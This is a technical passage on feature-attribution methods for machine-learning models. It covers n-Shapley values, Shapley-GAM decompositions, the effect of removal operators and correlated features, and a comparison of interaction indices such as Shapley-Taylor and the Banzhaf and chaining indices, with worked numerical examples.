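At $n=1$, the sums are 2 to 6 too high for every coalition except the full one. At $n=2$, they are 1 too low for single features and 1 too high for pairs, so the remaining error is spread evenly. At $n=3$, they are exact. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the pairwise interaction indices solve a weighted least-squares problem of this kind, and conjecture from numerical tests that the same holds for larger groups.

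The $n=2$ column is also the complete description of a different model,

$$h=x_1-x_2-x_3+7x_1x_2+3x_1x_3+3x_2x_3.$$

At the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0, $h$ and $f$ have the same scores for all single features and pairs, just as $g$ and $f$ have the same Shapley values. But $h$ falls when feature 2 appears alone, while $f$ stays at 0. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that different functions can share the same n-Shapley values at every order below the number of features.

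The distortion at $n=2$ can be much larger than in the running example. If a group of $t\ge2$ features has a dividend of 1, each pair inside it receives $1/(t-1)$ and each single feature receives $1/t-1/2$. In a group of ten, each of the 45 pairs receives about 0.11 and each feature receives −0.4. The pair scores sum to 5 and the single-feature scores to −4, so a joint effect of 1 produces scores whose absolute values sum to 9. None of these scores corresponds to an effect of a single feature or a pair.

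*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) makes the same criticism in general terms. If the order is lower than the true depth of the model's interactions, the index for a pair combines the pair's own dividend with those of larger groups. A reader who sees a score of 7 for {1, 2} cannot tell that only 4 of it belongs to the pair.

Fumagalli and colleagues show the benefits of pair scores by explaining a model's prediction of about $454,000 for a property in San Francisco. According to the Shapley values, the property's longitude and latitude each raise the predicted price. At $n=2$, the positive effect of latitude disappears, and the combination of the two coordinates accounts for the effect of location. This is sensible, since latitude alone does not identify a city. But latitude would also score close to zero at $n=2$ if it had a positive effect of its own and took part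 in larger groups with positive dividends. Ruling that out would require the higher orders.

Comparing neighbouring orders can also be unreliable. Because $B_3=0$, the scores of single features do not change between $n=3$ and $n=4$, even if the model has strong interactions among four features. The same happens between $n=5$ and $n=6$, because $B_5=0$. An analyst who wants to know whether four features interact should look at the scores for groups of four.

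### How larger groups fold into smaller ones

A general formula gives the share of every dividend in every score. Unrolling the recursion produces a direct definition,

$$\Phi_S^n=\sum_{k=0}^{n-|S|}B_k\sum_{\substack{K\subseteq N\setminus S\\|K|=k}}I(S\cup K),$$

and one can then replace each interaction index with its sum of dividends. Take the dividend of a group that consists of $S$ and $q$ added features. It enters the sum once for every way of choosing $k$ of those $q$ features as $K$. There are $\binom qk$ ways to do so, and the remaining $q-k$ features give the dividend a denominator of $q-k+1$. The total coefficient is therefore

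$$C_{r,q}=\sum_{k=0}^{r}\binom{q}{k}\frac{B_k}{q-k+1},\qquad r=n-|S|.$$

If the larger group still fits within the order, so that $1\le q\le r$, the sum includes every $k$ from 0 to $q$. Since $\binom qk/(q-k+1)=\binom{q+1}{k}/(q+1)$, it becomes

$$C_{r,q}=\frac1{q+1}\sum_{k=0}^{q}\binom{q+1}{k}B_k=0,$$

by the rule that defines the Bernoulli numbers. Only groups too large to have their own score are left:

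$$\Phi_S^n=m(S)+\sum_{\substack{K\subseteq N\setminus S\\|S|+|K|>n}}C_{n-|S|,\,|K|}\;m(S\cup K).$$

At $n=1$, a single feature's coefficient is $1/(q+1)$, the equal split of the Shapley value. At $n=2$, its coefficient for the trio is $C_{1,2}=\tfrac13-\tfrac12=-\tfrac16$, which gives features 2 and 3 their scores of −1.

The published formula contains a misprint, although the recursion is correct. Bordt and von Luxburg print $\binom rk$ where it should be $\binom qk$, both in the theorem and at the end of its proof. With the misprint, the coefficient would be $\tfrac13-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$, feature 2 would get 0.5 instead of −1, and the scores at $n=2$ would sum to 16.5.

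*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* contains a different error, printing the recursion with $B_{d-|S|}$ instead of $B_{n-|S|}$. In the running example, that would make the scores at $n=2$ sum to about 29.3.

One can also go from a higher order to a lower one without returning to the model. For the Shapley values, it is enough to divide each group's score equally among its members:

$$\Phi_i^1=\Phi_i^n+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}\Phi_{ij}^n+\dots+\frac1n\sum_{\substack{K\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\|K|=n-1}}\Phi_{K\cup\{i\}}^n.$$

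For feature 2 at $n=2$, this gives $-1+\tfrac72+\tfrac32=4$, its Shapley value. The paper's accompanying software can convert scores to lower orders in this way (*Welcome to the nshap Package!*, PyPI).

Bordt and von Luxburg also use the equal split to draw their explanations. Each feature has a bar with one coloured segment for each group size, and the signed segments sum to the feature's Shapley value. In the running example at $n=3$, feature 1 has three segments, feature 2 has two, and feature 3 has one, each with a value of 2. The chart shows how much of a feature's score comes from interactions of each size, but generally not which features interact.

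### The Shapley-GAM

So far, the scores describe one input. Bordt and von Luxburg's central result concerns the model as a function. It requires two conditions on the value function, which they call subset compliance:

- The value of $S$ depends only on the coordinates of $x$ that belong to $S$.
- The value of the full set of features is the model's output, $v(N)=f(x)$.

Now let the input vary, and write each dividend as a function of it:

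$$f_S(x_S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(x_L,L).$$

Every value on the right belongs to a subset of $S$. By the first condition, none of them depends on a feature outside $S$, so their sum is a function of $x_S$ alone. By the second condition, the dividends sum to $v(N)=f(x)$. They therefore form a functional decomposition of the model, with the constant $f_\emptyset=v(\emptyset)$. Bordt and von Luxburg call this decomposition the Shapley-GAM.

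The folding formula gives a short proof of the remaining step, that the n-Shapley values at $n=d$ equal these dividends. At full order, every group has its own score, so nothing folds into the smaller groups and $\Phi_S^d=m(S)$. Bordt and von Luxburg give a longer proof that counts how often each value of $v$ occurs and applies an identity for Bernoulli numbers. They acknowledge that, for a fixed input, the result follows from a 1997 theorem by Michel Grabisch. Grabisch and Labreuche state an inverse formula, also with Bernoulli numbers, that recovers every value of $v$ from the interaction indices. Bordt and von Luxburg add the interpretation of the dividends as functions of the features.

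For the running example with a baseline of 0, the Shapley-GAM has three terms, $2x_1$, $4x_1x_2$ and $6x_1x_2x_3$. The Shapley value of feature 1 is $2x_1+2x_1x_2+2x_1x_2x_3$, which depends on all three features. If $x_3$ rises from 1 to 2 while the others stay at 1, this value rises from 6 to 8. The feature's score at $n=2$ falls from 1 to 0. Its score at $n=3$ stays at 2 because it is just the term $2x_1$, which does not contain $x_3$. Plotting a feature's Shapley values against the feature itself therefore usually gives a cloud of points, while plotting its full-order scores gives a curve.

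Baseline, marginal, conditional and causal removal all satisfy both conditions. Replacing a missing image patch with a blurred copy of itself does not. The copy still contains information about the removed pixels, so the value of $S$ depends on features outside $S$. Dividends still exist for each image, but each dividend no longer depends only on its own patches.

If only the second condition fails, the decomposition describes a function other than the model. For example, in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, the terms at full order add up to the expected real outcome, not to a network's prediction. The paper computes n-Shapley values for causal models learned from four tabular datasets with five to eight features, and overlays the scores on the causal graphs. Higher orders showed the causal structure in finer detail, but the additional terms made the explanations harder to interpret.

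The number of scores is a serious obstacle. Ten features have 10 scores at $n=1$, 55 at $n=2$, 175 at $n=3$ and 1,023 at full order. An image with 196 patches has 19,306 scores at $n=2$. The *iSHAP* page on PyPI describes the explanations as often too large and complex to interpret, and offers a method that divides the features into a few groups that interact strongly. The resulting explanation is much shorter, but its terms are no longer guaranteed to reproduce the model exactly.

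### From a decomposition back to a value function

Bordt and von Luxburg also prove the converse. Take any functional decomposition $f(x)=\sum_S g_S(x_S)$, however one arrived at it, and define

$$v(x,S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}g_L(x_L).$$

Removing features then means deleting every term that contains any of them. This value function depends only on the coordinates in $S$ and equals $f(x)$ when all features are known, so it is subset-compliant. Since the dividends are the only numbers that add up to $v(S)$ for every coalition, they must be the terms $g_S$.

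Subset-compliant value functions and functional decompositions therefore correspond one to one, so choosing a removal operator also means choosing a decomposition of the model, and vice versa. For instance, the two ways of writing $x_1x_2$ above are its Shapley-GAMs for baselines of 0 and 1. At the input (1, 1), the first has a dividend of 1 for the pair, so each feature has a Shapley value of ½. In the second, all terms except the constant are zero, so both Shapley values are 0.

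The imperfect-copy example from the discussion of asymmetric Shapley values shows the effect of correlated data. The model is $f=x_2$, and the features have a correlation of 0.8.

| Removal operator | Term for $x_1$ | Term for $x_2$ | Term for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | $x_2$ | 0 |
| Conditional | $0.8x_1$ | $x_2$ | $-0.8x_1$ |

The terms in each row add up to the same model. Marginal removal gives the model's formula directly, while conditional removal adds a term for $x_1$ and cancels it in the term for the pair. Splitting that pair term equally between the two features gives the familiar scores of 0.4 and 0.6 at the input (1, 1).

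Enouen and Liu equate the conditional version with the functional ANOVA, a decomposition statisticians use to find the sources of a model's variation. They call an interaction synergy, meaning that the features produce something extra together, if the group's term tends to rise as the model's output rises. If the term tends to fall as the output rises, they call it redundancy, meaning that the features carry the same information, as in this example.

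A decomposition can correspond to a value function and still be a poor explanation. For example, we could put the whole of the running example into the three-feature term and set the other terms to zero. The matching value function is 0 unless all three features are known, and the Shapley values are 4, 4 and 4. If we added a fourth feature that the model ignores and put everything into the four-feature term, each feature would score 3, including the ignored one. Both decompositions meet the two conditions of subset compliance, so we need some other criterion to rule them out.

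Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, do this by constraining the decomposition itself so that one can extract the Shapley values for marginal removal from it. By the correspondence, marginal removal requires that when one averages over any set of features without regard to the others, all terms that contain at least one of those features sum to zero. If the running example's features are independent with mean 0, its terms $2x_1$, $4x_1x_2$ and $6x_1x_2x_3$ meet this requirement, since each averages to zero over any feature it contains. The version with a single term does not, because averaging over $x_3$ leaves $2x_1+4x_1x_2$.

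## What the recovered decomposition says about a model

At full order, n-Shapley values always add up to the model, but they may not show its structure. For instance, the running example has valid decompositions with three terms and with one. An analyst who wants to know which features a model combines also needs the explanation to contain no interactions above a certain size if the model has none. Whether this holds depends on the removal operator.

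### When an explanation recovers the model

Bordt and von Luxburg prove a recovery theorem for GAMs. Suppose $f$ is a GAM of order $n$ with terms $g_T$. Under marginal removal, its n-Shapley values of order $n$ are then exactly the terms of its Shapley-GAM,

$$\Phi_S^n(x)=f_S(x_S),$$

and these terms add up to the model without any groups of more than $n$ features. The same holds under conditional removal if the features are independent. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, two other methods of scoring groups, give the same numbers at order $n$, so for such a model the analyst does not have to choose between them.

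All three methods score a group by its own dividend plus weighted dividends of groups with more than $n$ members, so to prove that they agree, it is enough to show that those larger dividends are zero. If $S$ has more than $n$ members and $T$ has at most $n$, some feature $i$ belongs to $S$ but not to $T$. The contribution of $g_T$ to the dividend of $S$ is an alternating sum over coalitions, which form pairs that differ only in whether $i$ is known. Under marginal removal, knowing $i$ does not change the average of $g_T$, so the two terms in each pair cancel. Under conditional removal with dependent features, knowing $i$ can change that average, and the proof fails.

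For $n=1$, the theorem means that ordinary Shapley values under marginal removal recover the curves of an additive model, however strongly the features are correlated. Hiabu and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they conclude that, with correlated features, local explanations can be meaningful only if they specify all interactions.

The order $n$ is high enough if the scores inside every coalition $S$ add up to $v(S)-v(\emptyset)$. This happens exactly when no group larger than $n$ has a nonzero dividend at that input. In the running example, some of the sums are wrong at $n=2$ because the trio has a dividend. With ten features, the check requires all 1,024 values of $v$.

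The result also depends on which output the analyst explains. A logistic regression is additive in the log odds but not in the probability. If the log odds are $x_1+x_2$, the input is (2, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0), then in log odds each feature has a dividend of 2 and the pair has a dividend of 0. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88 with one feature and to 0.98 with both, so each feature has a dividend of 0.38 and the pair has a dividend of −0.28. This interaction comes entirely from the sigmoid that converts log odds into probabilities.

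### Interactions that come from the data

The independence condition matters even for a very simple model. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $s$. Under conditional removal, knowing $x_1$ changes the expected value of $x_2$ from 0 to $sx_1$, and vice versa, so

$$v(\{1\})=(1+s)x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=(1+s)x_2,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=x_1+x_2.$$

Since $v(\emptyset)=0$, the dividend of the pair is

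$$x_1+x_2-(1+s)x_1-(1+s)x_2=-s(x_1+x_2).$$

The explanation includes an interaction term even though the model has no interaction. With $s=0.8$ and the input (1, 0), the terms are 1.8 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and −0.8 for the pair, and the Shapley values are 1.4 for $x_1$ and −0.4 for $x_2$. Marginal removal gives 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and no interaction.

Gevaert and Saeys use the same example but print $v(\{1\})=x_1-s/2$, and a similar expression for feature 2, which makes the interaction a constant $s$. This must be wrong, because averaging $v(\{1\})$ over all values of $x_1$ has to give the model's overall average, which is 0. The error also gives the interaction the wrong sign at the input (1, 1), where a positive correlation makes the features partly redundant and the interaction should be negative. The general formulas of Fumagalli and colleagues confirm that the correct value is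 $-s(x_1+x_2)$. Gevaert and Saeys are still right that conditional removal can create interactions between features that the model only adds.

Whether to call the interaction false depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data. Theorems by Enouen and Liu show a drawback of counting redundancy as an interaction: when features are correlated, the models without conditional interactions are a proper subset of the additive models.

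Redundancy can also hide an interaction that the model does have. For the model $x_1x_2$ with the same data, conditional removal gives each feature a term of $s(x_i^2-1)$ and the pair a term of

$$x_1x_2-s(x_1^2+x_2^2)+s.$$

At the input (2, 2) with $s=0.8$, the output is 4, the constant is 0.8, each feature scores 2.4 and the pair scores −1.6. A reader would see two positive effects and a negative interaction, although the model multiplies its two inputs.

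Causal removal does not satisfy the theorem's conditions either. Bordt and von Luxburg write marginal removal with the do-operator, but their proof applies it to the model's inputs, not to causes in the data. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, causal removal gives the sum $x_1+x_2$ an interaction of $-sx_1$, because setting $x_1$ also shifts $x_2$.

### What the baseline can and cannot change

With baseline or marginal removal, the terms still depend on the reference values. For a baseline $(b_1,b_2)$, the product splits as follows:

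$$x_1x_2=b_1b_2+b_2(x_1-b_1)+b_1(x_2-b_2)+(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2).$$

At the input (3, 3), the output is always 9, but its division varies widely:

| Baseline | Constant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 12 | 0 | −3 |

Even the sign of an interaction depends on the choice of baseline, so a report that two features reinforce each other at a given input is incomplete without that baseline.

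However, no baseline can remove the interaction for all inputs. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes $x_1x_2$ by 0 when $x_2=0$ and by 1 when $x_2=1$, whereas the change in a sum $h_1(x_1)+h_2(x_2)$ would be the same for every value of $x_2$.

Gevaert and Saeys generalise this observation. They define a dependency structure as a list of feature groups, none contained in another, such that the model is a sum of functions that each use the features of one group. For $x_1+x_2x_3$, the groups {1} and {2, 3} form such a list. The single group {1, 2, 3} does too, but it is larger than necessary. They prove that every function has exactly one minimal dependency structure, meaning that no decomposition can split its groups further.

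The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a function had two different minimal structures. At least one of them would contain a group $U$ that does not fit inside any group of the other. Setting the two decompositions equal and solving for the term of $U$ expresses that term as a sum of functions, none of which uses all of $U$. Fixing every feature outside $U$ at some value does not change the term of $U$, but each function in the sum then uses only part of $U$. One can therefore break $U$ into smaller groups, so the structure that contains $U$ was not minimal.

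The minimal structure differs between the two models, even though their Shapley values are the same. For $g=6x_1+4x_2+2x_3$ it consists of {1}, {2} and {3}, while for the running example it is the single group {1, 2, 3}. But it doesn't show how large the effects are. The running example would have the same structure if the coefficient of $x_1x_2x_3$ were 0.001 instead of 6. A network that mixes all its inputs, even slightly, will often have a single group containing every feature.

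The theorem also assumes that every combination of feature values is a possible input. If two features are always equal in the data, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$ give the same output on every data point, but only the first has an interaction. The minimal structure therefore depends on the whole function, including its behaviour off the data manifold.

Gevaert and Saeys call a decomposition minimal if it never uses a larger group than necessary. They show that marginal removal is minimal and conditional removal is not. The largest groups with nonzero terms under marginal removal are therefore the groups of the minimal structure. An analyst has to check the terms at many inputs to find them, because a term can be zero at one input by coincidence. In the product above, the pair's term is zero whenever either feature equals its baseline value.

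### Conditions that make a decomposition unique

Minimality determines the largest groups but not how to divide the output among the smaller groups they contain. Statisticians usually settle this with the functional ANOVA. When features are independent, its terms average to zero and are uncorrelated, so the variance of the model's output is the sum of the terms' variances. Fumagalli and colleagues note that this no longer holds when features are dependent, although other definitions can restore uniqueness. One, which Giles Hooker published in 2007, requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of that term's features.

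Hiabu and colleagues' condition for marginal removal requires that when features are averaged out, the terms containing any of them sum to zero. They prove that exactly one decomposition of a given model meets this condition, and that the result is the same whichever decomposition one starts from.

The condition for conditional removal is the same, except that the average is over cases that share the known features' values. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) connects this form of the Shapley value to the functional ANOVA. According to Gevaert and Saeys, Herren and Hahn also use tests for interactions to choose which coalitions to sample.

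The table applies the three conditions to the sum and the product of two standard normal features with correlation $s$, where $a=s/(1+s^2)$. In every row, the constant is 0 for the sum and $s$ for the product.

| Condition | Sum: feature $i$ | Sum: pair | Product: feature $i$ | Product: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker's | $x_i$ | 0 | $a(x_i^2-1)$ | $x_1x_2-a(x_1^2+x_2^2)+a(1-s^2)$ |
| Marginal | $x_i$ | 0 | $-s$ | $x_1x_2+s$ |
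| Conditional | $(1+s)x_i$ | $-s(x_1+x_2)$ | $s(x_i^2-1)$ | $x_1x_2-s(x_1^2+x_2^2)+s$ |

All three agree when $s=0$. With correlated features, Hooker's condition avoids the false interaction in the sum, but it still produces curved single-feature terms for the product, because $x_1^2$ helps predict $x_1x_2$. The name "functional ANOVA" is therefore ambiguous for correlated data. Enouen and Liu use it for the conditional version, while Fumagalli and colleagues use it for the baseline, marginal and conditional versions.

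Correlation also affects the marginal terms, but in the following example it only adds or subtracts a constant. Hiabu and colleagues consider the model $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$ with standardised features, a correlation of 0.3 and the input (1, −0.7). The term for $x_1$ is 0.4 and the pair's term is −0.8, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $0.4-0.4=0$. With a correlation of 0, the terms would be 1 and −1.4, and the Shapley value would be 0.3. To stop a feature's shares of the terms from cancelling in a measure of importance, Hiabu and colleagues suggest adding up their absolute values, which gives 0.8 instead of 0 when the correlation is 0.3.

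An advantage of their condition is that each single-feature term, plus the constant, is the feature's partial dependence plot, a familiar plot of the average prediction as that feature varies. They also propose removing bias by deleting every term that contains a protected feature such as gender. This prevents the model from using gender directly. But if gender influences occupation and the model has a term for occupation alone, that term stays, and average predictions for men and women can still differ.

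Gevaert and Saeys raise a subtler problem with marginal removal, which is that its interaction terms may not be pure. Decomposing a pure interaction term again should return only that term. For the model $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ with features of mean zero, the pair's term is $x_1x_2+c$, where $c$ is the average of $x_1x_2$ in the data. Decomposing this term again also produces a constant of $2c$ and a term of $-c$ for each feature. Drawing each removed feature separately avoids the problem but ignores all correlations. They regard a precise definition of a pure interaction as an open problem.

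### Interaction degree and accuracy

Bordt and von Luxburg tested recovery on a GAM without interactions. They trained it on 2016 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then explained it with the default version of Kernel SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values under marginal removal. They plotted the estimates for one feature, the area where a person works, against the model's curve for that feature, and the points lay almost exactly on it. The theorem already guarantees this for exact values, so the test shows that the estimation error was small in this case. They explained the GAM's decision function, not its predicted probabilities, which would have had interactions.

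They also measured how much various models rely on interactions. Their measure is the average size of the groups in the Shapley-GAM, weighted by the absolute values of the terms. Leaving out the constant, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{S}|S|\,|f_S(x_S)|\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{S}|f_S(x_S)|\right]}.$$

An additive model scores 1. For the running example at the input (1, 1, 1), the terms of 2, 4 and 6 give $(1\cdot2+2\cdot4+3\cdot6)/12\approx2.3$.

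Bordt and von Luxburg compared GAMs without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which classify a case from the most similar past cases. The four datasets covered commuting times, incomes, credit risk and iris species, and each had at most ten features.

The GAMs were fairly accurate throughout, though some model with interactions was usually slightly better on the more complex datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifiers tended to be less accurate than the GAMs despite their very high interaction degrees. The best accuracy therefore seems to require some interaction, but some classifiers use more than they need. Bordt and von Luxburg add that a high degree does not make a model hard to explain, since one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the similar cases.

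The degree depends on the conventions of the decomposition, including the baseline. For the product $x_1x_2$ at the input (3, 3), the degree is 2 with a baseline of 0, 1.5 with a baseline of 1 and 1.2 with a baseline of 2. Many tiny terms can also add up to a high degree, because the measure counts each term in full even if they cancel one another. In one explanation of the nearest-neighbour classifier for commuting, the largest single-feature term was 0.25, while the term for one group of four features was −0.0135, but ten features form 210 groups of four.

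None of the four classifiers is a deep network. Enouen and Liu later provided indirect evidence about neural networks by comparing their accuracy with that of additive models:

| Task and measure | Neural network | GAM of order 1 | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, normalised squared error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Type of tree cover, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
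| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

On the two tabular tasks, a GAM with a few interactions did slightly better than the network. On the photographs, each feature is an image patch, and the GAM with interactions combines blocks of 3 × 3 patches. It still did much worse than the network. Enouen and Liu infer that the network needs interactions among distant patches or larger groups, but they acknowledge that a better additive architecture might narrow the gap.

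These results show what the tasks require, but not which interactions the networks use. Enouen and Liu nevertheless use them to propose a practical test, in which Shapley values are generally trustworthy if a GAM can match the black-box model's accuracy or reproduce its predictions. Matching accuracy is not enough, because models with similar accuracy had very different interaction degrees in Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison. Reproducing the predictions is a better test, but even a perfectly additive model, such as $x_1+x_2$, can have interactions under conditional removal.

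### Do Shapley values approximate the model locally?

Bordt and von Luxburg point out that Shapley values do not depend on the model's behaviour near the input being explained, although people often call them local explanations because they explain one input at a time. The values are unrelated to the gradient, which measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input, and in Bordt and von Luxburg's view they do not approximate the function locally.

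A feature's Shapley value may not predict the effect of a small change in that feature, as two single-feature models show with a baseline of −1 and an input of 1. A step function that outputs 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones has a Shapley value of 1, although its slope at the input is 0. The function $x^2$ has a Shapley value of 0, because it equals 1 at both points, although its slope at the input is 2.

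Shapley values do approximate something, however. Enouen and Liu recall a result from 1988 by Charnes and colleagues, which shows that they are the best additive fit to the value function. Among all scores that sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, they minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\subsetneq N}\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\left[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\right]^2.$$

With three features, all six coalitions in this sum have the same weight. In the running example, the coalition {1} contains only feature 1, so that feature's score should be close to 2. The coalition {2, 3} leaves out only feature 1, and its value of 0 and the total of 12 imply a score of 12 for feature 1. The best compromise is the midpoint, 7. The same calculation gives 5 for feature 2 and 3 for feature 3. These scores sum to 15 but must sum to 12, so subtracting 1 from each gives the Shapley values of 6, 4 and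 2.

Bordt and von Luxburg are therefore right about approximation near an input, but the fit is local in that it concerns only one input and its masked versions. These versions can lie far from the input because masking replaces whole features with reference values.

Adding interaction scores at a single input improves the fit to the coalitions but does not give the model's slope. At full order, the step function still has a single score of 1, and $x^2$ a single score of 0. Predicting small changes requires the terms of the decomposition as functions over a range of inputs. The slopes of these terms, where they exist, add up to the slope of the model.

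## Scoring groups of features: the competing interaction indices

At order $n$, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the same scores if the model has no interactions among more than $n$ features. Otherwise their scores differ, because each index has its own rule for dividing the dividends of groups with more than $n$ features, which get no scores of their own.

### Why the old axioms leave a choice

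The four axioms behind the Shapley value extend easily to groups. Linearity is unchanged. The null axiom requires a score of zero for every group that contains a feature with no effect. Symmetry requires a group's score to stay the same when one of its features is swapped for an interchangeable one. Efficiency requires the scores of all groups up to the chosen order to sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.

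Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, stress that these axioms no longer determine a unique index. To see why, take three features with a joint dividend of 1 and no other dividends. At order 2 the trio has no score of its own, so the dividend has to go to the single features and the pairs. By symmetry, each feature gets the same amount $a$ and each pair the same amount $b$, and efficiency requires

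$$3a+3b=1.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has many solutions. Setting $a=\tfrac13$ and $b=0$ gives the ordinary Shapley values, while $a=0$ and $b=\tfrac13$ gives everything to the pairs. n-Shapley values use $a=-\tfrac16$ and $b=\tfrac12$. The axioms do not even require a pair's own dividend to go to the pair, since $2a+b=1$ also has many solutions.

Each index therefore needs a further condition. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) describes how to extend the Shapley value uniquely to groups as an open question.

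### Interaction as a change in value

Game theorists first studied interaction to measure how players affect one another, not to divide a total among them. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal write in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that Guillermo Owen probably made the first attempt, a score for pairs of players. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch extended it to larger groups.

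The result is the Shapley interaction index, which n-Shapley values take as their starting point. With $d$ features, and with $s$ and $t$ for the sizes of $S$ and $T$, it is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{1}{d-s+1}\binom{d-s}{t}^{-1}\Delta_S v(T).$$

Each coalition size gets the same total weight, $1/(d-s+1)$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. In the running example, the index for features 1 and 2 is 7, the average of their two discrete derivatives, 4 and 10.

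In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) show that linearity, symmetry and a version of the null axiom make every index a weighted sum of discrete derivatives. The weights can depend only on the sizes of the sets, but are otherwise free. To determine them, Grabisch and Roubens add a recursive axiom, which requires a group's interaction to equal the interaction of the group without feature $j$ when $j$ is always present, minus the same quantity when $j$ is always absent.

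For features 1 and 2, the calculation uses two smaller games. In the first, feature 2 is always present, and feature 1 adds 6 without feature 3 and 12 with it, so its Shapley value is 9. In the second, feature 2 is absent, and feature 1 adds 2 with or without feature 3, so its Shapley value is 2. The difference between the two values is again 7.

Fujimoto and colleagues call this axiom "tailor-made" and replace it with a condition on partnerships. A partnership is a group whose members have no effect unless all of them are present. It therefore behaves like a single player, and its interaction score must equal the value it would have if its members were merged into one.

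To derive the index from this condition, suppose a group $T$ has a dividend of 1 and every other group has a dividend of 0. Every smaller group $S$ inside $T$ is then a partnership. Merging the members of $S$ leaves $|T|-|S|+1$ interchangeable players, who share the dividend equally, so $S$ must have a score of $1/(|T|-|S|+1)$. Linearity extends the result to all games.

The Banzhaf interaction index follows from the same condition, starting from the Banzhaf value. It gives every coalition the same weight, $1/2^{d-s}$. With three features, each pair has only two coalitions to average over, and its score is the same as under the Shapley interaction index. But in a pure four-way interaction of size 1, a pair scores 1/4 under the Banzhaf index and 1/3 under the Shapley index.

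Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, propose a third average, based on chains of coalitions that grow from the empty set to the full set. Its weights are

$$\frac{s}{s+t}\binom{d}{s+t}^{-1}.$$

These weights correspond to adding the features in random order until all of $S$ is present, then taking the discrete derivative of $S$ given the other features added so far. Larger coalitions therefore get more weight. For features 1 and 2, the index is $\tfrac13\cdot4+\tfrac23\cdot10=8$.

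Gevaert and Saeys give the formula for the chaining interaction index under the name "Shapley interaction index". Both indices equal the Shapley value for single features, but the chaining formula violates the partnership condition that Gevaert and Saeys state with it. In a pure trio with a dividend of 1, it gives each pair 2/3, while the Shapley interaction index gives 1/2.

Under all three indices, the scores of single features and pairs in the running example sum to far more than 12. Gevaert and Saeys explain that this makes sense in game theory, because the players have already divided the whole payoff among themselves. The pair scores only show who works well together and are not a second payment. An explanation of a model, by contrast, usually tries to separate a feature's own effect from its joint effects, so it may need shares that add up to the total. n-Shapley values ensure this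 by correcting the scores of smaller groups.

### Shapley-Taylor: no leftovers for the smaller groups

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) defines an index that satisfies efficiency by construction. Each group smaller than the chosen order gets its own dividend as its score. For a group whose size equals the order, the score is the average, over random orderings of all features, of the group's discrete derivative given the features that come before all of its members.

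In the running example at order 2, the single features score 2, 0 and 0. Feature 3 comes before both features 1 and 2 in a third of the orderings, so the pair {1, 2} scores $\tfrac23\cdot4+\tfrac13\cdot10=6$. The other two pairs score 2 each.

The added axiom, interaction distribution, requires any smaller group inside a model's single pure interaction to score zero unless that group has the largest permitted size. For the trio with a dividend of 1, this sets $a=0$, and efficiency then gives $b=\tfrac13$. In general, when a group exceeds the largest permitted size, its subsets of that size share its dividend equally.

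The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point. If each feature in the running example is present independently with probability $p$, the expected output is $2p+4p^2+6p^3$. The slope at $p=0$ is 2, which is the sum of the single-feature scores. The straight-line approximation from $p=0$ therefore gives 2 at $p=1$, where the true output is 12. The remainder, 10, is the sum of the pair scores.

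Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for the Shapley-Taylor index with the model $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is 0 or 1. They expect each feature to score 1 and the three pairs to share $c$ equally, and their index gives these scores. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, for a total of $3c/2$. For a product of $d$ features, its pair scores sum to $d/2$, although the output is 1 when every feature is 1.

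They add that subtracting the excess from the single features can make their scores negative. They print the corrected score as $1-c/3$, which is negative for $c>3$. Their own formula gives

$$1+\frac c3-\frac12\left(\frac c2+\frac c2\right)=1-\frac c6,$$

so the sign changes only when $c$ is above 6. The objection still applies to strong interactions.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also use the example of a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair and −2 for the trio. They find the zeros unexpected for a model that is "all about interaction" and call −2 non-intuitive. The Shapley-Taylor index at order 2 gives 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair.

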